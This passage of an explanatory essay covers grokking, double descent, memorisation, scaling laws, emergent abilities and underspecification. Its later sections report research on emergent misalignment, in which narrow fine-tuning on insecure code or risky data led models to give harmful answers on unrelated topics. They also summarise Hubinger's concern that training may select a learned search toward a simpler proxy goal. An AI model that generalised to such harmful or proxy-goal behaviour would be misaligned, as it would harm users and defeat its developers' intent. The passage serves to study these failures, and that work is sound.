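where γᵢ is the highest share it can reach, αᵢ is its learning speed and bᵢ is the midpoint of its rise. When several patterns fit an example, the model averages how well they generalise, unless training prefers one of them.

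Suppose the heuristic fits 60% of the examples and is right on 90% of the corresponding new inputs. Test accuracy starts at 54%. Once the overfitting pattern fits everything but is always wrong on new inputs, test accuracy falls to 27%. If the slow pattern then fits 80% of the examples, generalises perfectly and is preferred, test accuracy rises to about 85%, and this fall and rise is double descent. If the heuristic instead fits only 2% of the examples and the slow pattern fits all of them, test accuracy goes from about 2% to 1% and then to 100%, which looks like grokking.

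Davies and colleagues found such a heuristic in modular division. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts its test accuracy above chance. They also predicted that grokking would occur as networks get larger, not only as they train for longer. When they trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps, test loss fell, rose sharply around the size at which the networks could fit the training data, and eventually fell again. This successful prediction supports their model more strongly than its ability to reproduce both curves, since a model with so many adjustable numbers could reproduce many shapes.

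Power and colleagues thought grokking was distinct from double descent because generalisation comes far beyond the interpolation threshold, whereas a double-descent peak is near it. Weight decay also seems to have opposite effects on the two, since it speeds up grokking but prevented networks from learning slow features in some studies of double descent. Davies and colleagues suggest that it speeds up grokking by hindering memorisation, which could also explain why it reduces the double-descent peak, but not why it would block slow features. They also acknowledge that their model makes an artificial assumption. In the model, whether the network gets an input right depends on whether that input was in the training set, while a real network's answer depends only on the input and the weights.

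A more serious problem is that linear regression still shows the double descent peak when one calculates the minimum-norm solution directly, with no training over time. Different learning speeds can't explain that peak, though they remain a plausible explanation for many cases in which test error changes during training.

There are other attempts to explain grokking and double descent together. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) starts from the competition between memorising and generalising circuits and predicts that double descent over model size should disappear when there is enough training data. This prediction is more specific than a claim about learning speeds, so it is easier to test. Jeffares and colleagues had seen a gap open in double descent between a model's effective number of parameters on training inputs and on new ones, and they found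 that the same gap opens in grokking. This is a more modest connection, because the two phenomena can have the gap in common without having the same cause. Kubo and colleagues, who list several of these attempts, conclude that the mechanism behind deep double descent is still not fully understood.

### Memorisation in language models

Researchers have had more success measuring how much language models memorise than working out how they do it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation through compression, since a model that predicts a passage well can help encode it in fewer bits. To exclude what the trained model could have predicted from general knowledge, the paper compares that model with a reference model. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised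 40 bits.

In the first experiment, small transformers trained on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, stored no more than about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data there was. A model with a million parameters can therefore memorise about 5,100 of these strings, each with 64 tokens and 704 bits.

On real text, test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues call the start of generalisation here "grokking", although it happens as the dataset grows, not late in a training run. This makes it closer to the toy experiments with polygons. One theory they mention is that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to save space by sharing information between them.

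The small networks suggest that limited capacity is not always the cause. Jermyn's results pointed to the frequency of features rather than capacity. The modular-addition network also had plenty of capacity. Its 3,831 training answers contain about 26,000 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter in its own models. If that figure applies, about 33,000 parameters would be enough to memorise the answers, and the network had roughly 226,000. It still generalised, probably because weight decay penalised memorising.

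Large language models usually train on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, since they measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, but even a large error would leave the model's capacity far below the size of its training data. They also found that, for large datasets without duplicates, models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so reproducing a passage does not prove that a model memorised it.

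These results describe the average passage after duplicates have been carefully removed. Jermyn's repeated example suggests how a model far past the transition overall could still devote space to memorising a text that appears many times, even if it generalises on nearly everything else.

It is also unclear whether memorised text inside a language model looks anything like a polygon. Morris and colleagues counted bits and did not examine the circuits that store them. Memorisation can be hard to explain even in a small network. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes one trained to learn a random table of zeros and ones. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter, spread over all its neurons. The best hand-designed method the report gives stored only 1.58, and it is unknown how the network did better.

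Grokking may also occur in language models. Kubo and colleagues cite a report of it during pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. But a language model learns many skills, perhaps at different times, so its overall loss could fall smoothly even if some of those skills change suddenly. Nanda and colleagues relied on a lot of manual work and on measures that apply to one arithmetic task. To track a language model's skill in the same way, researchers would first have to find the circuit behind it, without being able to test it on every possible input.

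## Whether such regularities make a network's behaviour predictable

Double descent and similar findings concern a network's average error, which is not enough to show whether its behaviour in particular cases can be predicted. Double descent surprised many theorists, and some people conclude from this that nobody can foresee what training will produce. Researchers can now reproduce it on demand and even calculate it exactly for linear regression, and other people conclude from such regularities that developers can forecast how a network will behave.

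### The argument from surprise

Statistical theory predicted that the largest models would overfit, but they did very well. According to the argument, this shows that theorists have no sound account of what training produces, so nobody can foresee what the next network will do.

Several researchers interviewed in Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) come close to this conclusion. Lauro Langosco said nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until its developers had trained and tested it. Mikhail Belkin, whose team named double descent, said it is very hard to know what to expect without a fundamental theory.

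Belkin and Alicia Curth disagree about how surprising large models are. Belkin thought his team's theory explained the basics of double descent, but after developers built models that could speak 100 languages, he concluded that the theory had not even begun to explain them. Curth, who attributes double descent to how researchers count parameters, accepts that much about large models remains unexplained, but thinks researchers already have all the mathematics they need to explain it.

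If Curth is right, the argument's starting point is weaker, because the problem lay less with classical theory than with the measure researchers used when applying it. Her point does not solve Belkin's puzzle, though. An effective number of parameters might explain why a large model has a low error, but not how it learned to translate.

Even if Belkin is right, the theorists' surprise does not imply that networks behave unpredictably, because people can make forecasts without a working theory. People made useful tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides, by recording past tides and extending the pattern. The theorists were also surprised only that average error was lower than they expected on inputs much like the training data. That is little evidence about whether a particular network will do something unexpected on a particular input.

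Theorists were confident about a basic question and got it wrong, so we should be wary of any theory of deep learning, optimistic or pessimistic, that researchers have tested only on the cases it was designed to explain. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the work on deep double descent, gave Heaven a better reason to doubt forecasts when he said that, even with a finished model, it is hard to explain why certain abilities appeared when they did.

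### The argument from regularity

The opposing argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The average error of networks follows stable curves as they grow.
2. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training favours simple ones.
3. A simple solution handles new inputs in much the same way as old ones.
4. Developers can therefore forecast how a new network will behave.

The best evidence for stable curves comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in simpler notation is

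loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. Developers estimate the other five numbers by training models of several sizes. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If a and b are both 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the second term, and using ten times as much data halves the third. Compute is proportional to p × d, so halving both terms, which make up the reducible part of the loss, takes 100 times as much compute.

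Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But fitting a curve to existing results is easier than using it to make decisions. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters much faster than data, and early language models were under-trained as a result. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Other researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the small models.

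Lourie and colleagues fitted such a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The result depended heavily on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They could not see a law with 4 or 16 combinations, but with 256 the prediction was accurate. Researchers who do too little tuning can therefore miss a law that exists.

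The forecasts became unreliable further from the data. The researchers fitted the law several times, using a separate set of 128 training runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data and then diverged, largely because their estimates of E, the irreducible loss, varied widely. Extrapolation can magnify small errors in the measured loss. If the loss is 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 at three scales, each with 100 times the compute of the last, the reducible part halves each time, so E is 2.0 and the next loss should be 2.125. If the third measurement had been 2.27 instead, the same method would give 2.16 for the next loss and 2.07 for E. The error of 0.02 doubles in the next loss and almost quadruples in E.

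Errors like this can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer. One design appeared to overtake the other eventually if each had its own E, but not if both had the same E.

Wilson gives some evidence that training favours simple solutions. A convolutional network has a built-in tendency to respond in the same way to an object wherever it appears in a picture. A vision transformer does not have this tendency built in, but Wilson cites a finding that, after training, it can show the tendency even more strongly than a convolutional network does. Training can therefore produce a regularity that nobody designed into the network. But Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and his argument is about generalisation, not predicting what a particular model will do.

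### From loss to particular skills

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by other researchers that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided they trained on the same data. This finding helps developers decide which of two designs is more efficient, but they can't use it to predict which capabilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached.

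Forecasts for individual tasks have a mixed record. In the best case, a model's score on a task is a linear function of some simple transformation of its loss, so developers can extend the line to larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in this way. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much from model to model, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

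The trend for a task also depended on the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another. Both studies used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text changed which collection of training text seemed better for a task. The researchers used existing results, and they think better methods may eventually make more tasks predictable. For now, they recommend checking that a trend exists for a given task and setup before relying on it.

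### Sudden skills and smooth progress

Jumps in performance are the hardest to forecast. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

A model's failure at a task can also mislead people about what larger models will do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without a major change in design.

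*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
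|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If only perfect answers counted, modest, steady progress on individual steps would look like a jump from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Small tests exaggerate the jump. A model with a step accuracy of 0.5 gets about one task in 1,000 completely right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

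Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the option the model ranked highest was correct and none otherwise.

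Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection and thought it incomplete. They found that small models' loss on emergent tasks improves well before their scores do, which supports the view that strict scoring hides progress. But the improvement in loss didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also point out that abilities emerge on classification tasks, where small errors can't add up over a long answer. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

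Partial credit is useful for forecasting, but the jump still matters to a person who needs all ten steps done correctly. A developer who knew the step accuracy could forecast the last column of the table, but small errors would matter. If they forecast a step accuracy of 0.95 and it turned out to be 0.97, the model would succeed 74% of the time instead of the predicted 60%.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that jumps can depend on the random seed, a cause neither side had emphasised. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Some seeds therefore produced a smooth curve as the models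 grew, and others produced a sudden jump.

Suppose the chance of landing in the successful group is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, equally likely at the second or third size, and a 20% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. One run at each size can't show that the underlying probability rises steadily.

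Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of loss, so scoring alone did not create them. They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. Training many copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the model's last attention layer and output weights with 80 different seeds and continued training. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new training data, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format reliably. Partial resetting is only a substitute for full retraining, but the results imply that developers should sometimes forecast how likely a model is to have a skill, rather than forecast a single score.

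### Equal scores on one test, different behaviour elsewhere

Scaling laws and skill forecasts usually assume that new inputs resemble the test data. When they don't, even a correct forecast of the test score can be of little use for predicting behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways the data do not determine. Jeffares and van der Schaar say double descent played a key role in making researchers rethink this and other basic ideas.

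Suppose two networks learn to tell cows from camels, and in 95% of the training and test pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The first network uses only the background, while the second uses the animal's shape. Both get 95% of the test pictures right. On new pictures where either animal is equally likely to be on grass or sand, the first network gets 50% right and the second still gets 95%. The original test scores give no reason to expect this difference, and a larger test set from the same source would not help.

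Models can differ in this way even when only their random seeds differ. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training runs can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, even in larger models, although their differences on familiar inputs may be harmless. In their own experiments, single-layer networks performed perfectly on sequences of familiar length but failed on longer ones, however wide the networks were.

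Underspecification is a serious problem for the argument from regularity. Stable error curves describe only what networks with equal scores have in common. A preference for simple solutions does not necessarily favour the right one, since the rule "grass means cow" may well be simpler than a description of a cow's shape. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing on pictures with unusual backgrounds, but only for the backgrounds they think to test.

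### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers also failed to predict a more dramatic effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or otherwise unwanted answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident.

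*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative experiment, in which the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The text was nearly identical, so the code itself could not explain the misalignment. The models seem to have learned the intent that the examples implied.

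Other researchers have seen the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A direction for honesty that the researchers had found in the original model still worked after fine-tuning, since shifting the activations in that direction cut the rate to between 20% and 25%.

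Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can change a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it in GPT-4o, but in only 2 of 12 open models did it appear consistently across random seeds. Measurement may account for some of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that this rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

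One explanation is that the original model already represents a malicious character, and the narrow examples strengthen it. Researchers tested this in the work on persona subspaces and found a small set of directions, common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data, in a model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Removing them from the weight updates instead made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the misalignment is broad merely because of where the updates happen to fall.

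This is good causal evidence that the directions matter in that model, but it doesn't settle the general explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that previous explanations depend too much on complicated and subjective manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines whether the broad change would be surprising given the original model, as measured by how similarly that model represents the training examples and the test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

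*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer to each would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide what to check. But the researchers already had the test questions and knew that narrow training could have broad effects, which someone first had to discover by asking a coding model about something other than code.

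Developers could not have predicted emergent misalignment by watching the training loss alone. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appeared late, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. Developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier, but this was harder when the training topic was close to the test questions. Larger models were also more susceptible, so a developer who tried the data on a small model first might have seen no problem. Emergent misalignment supports the argument from surprise better than double descent does, because it concerns behaviour instead of average error. But the experiments with early stopping and persona directions show that an unexpected change can have causes that researchers can find and control.

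### A simple solution might be the wrong one

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites an argument that making a model misaligned in general is easier than confining the misalignment to one task. If so, a bias in training toward easy or simple solutions could cause emergent misalignment instead of preventing it.

Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) had used double descent to make a more general version of this point. It argued that inductive biases still matter as models and datasets grow, whereas some people had expected them to matter less because the data would determine the solution. Hubinger reasoned that models beyond the interpolation threshold all fit the training data perfectly, so the larger ones must generalise better because of the training procedure's inductive biases. If these biases roughly favour simplicity, larger models can be simpler than smaller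 ones in the sense that matters for generalisation, despite having more parameters.

He worried that a network might learn to search for actions that achieve some goal, because a general search procedure can be a simple way to do well on many inputs. The goal it learned could also be a simple substitute for the intended one. Suppose a developer trains a robot to fetch the parcel named in an order, and in every training warehouse that parcel has a green sticker. "Fetch the parcel with the green sticker" is simpler than reading the order and works equally well in training. In a warehouse with different stickers, the robot could still be good at fetching parcels but fetch the wrong one.

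One commenter on the post objected that early stopping removes the peak, which is usually true. Hubinger replied that his broader point was that larger models have better inductive biases, which doesn't depend on the peak.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs in some settings but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their training data. Hubinger's comparison covers only models with no training error, so it would not apply to such systems. Large language models trained on most of their text only once seem to fit Shah's description.

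Another objection is that "simple" can mean either that a function is smooth, so that small changes to the input have small effects, or that it has a short description. A signal that jumps between two values every second has a short description but is not smooth, while a gently wandering curve can be smooth but take many numbers to describe. The evidence from double descent mostly concerns smoothness or small weights, whereas Hubinger's worry about search procedures depends on short descriptions.

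Search also may not be compact inside a neural network. A program can run the same loop a thousand times, but an ordinary network needs separate weights for each repetition. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because they reuse the same weights for each new word.

These objections seriously weaken the link between double descent and learned goals. Larger networks might also generalise better because they average more, as in the experiments on effective parameters, and not because they are simpler. But the conclusion that a simple solution need not be the intended one doesn't depend on double descent. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they fit the training data equally well, and a preference for simplicity will favour the intended goal only if it is the simpler of the two. Shah agreed that the case for worrying about learned search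 should not depend on double descent.
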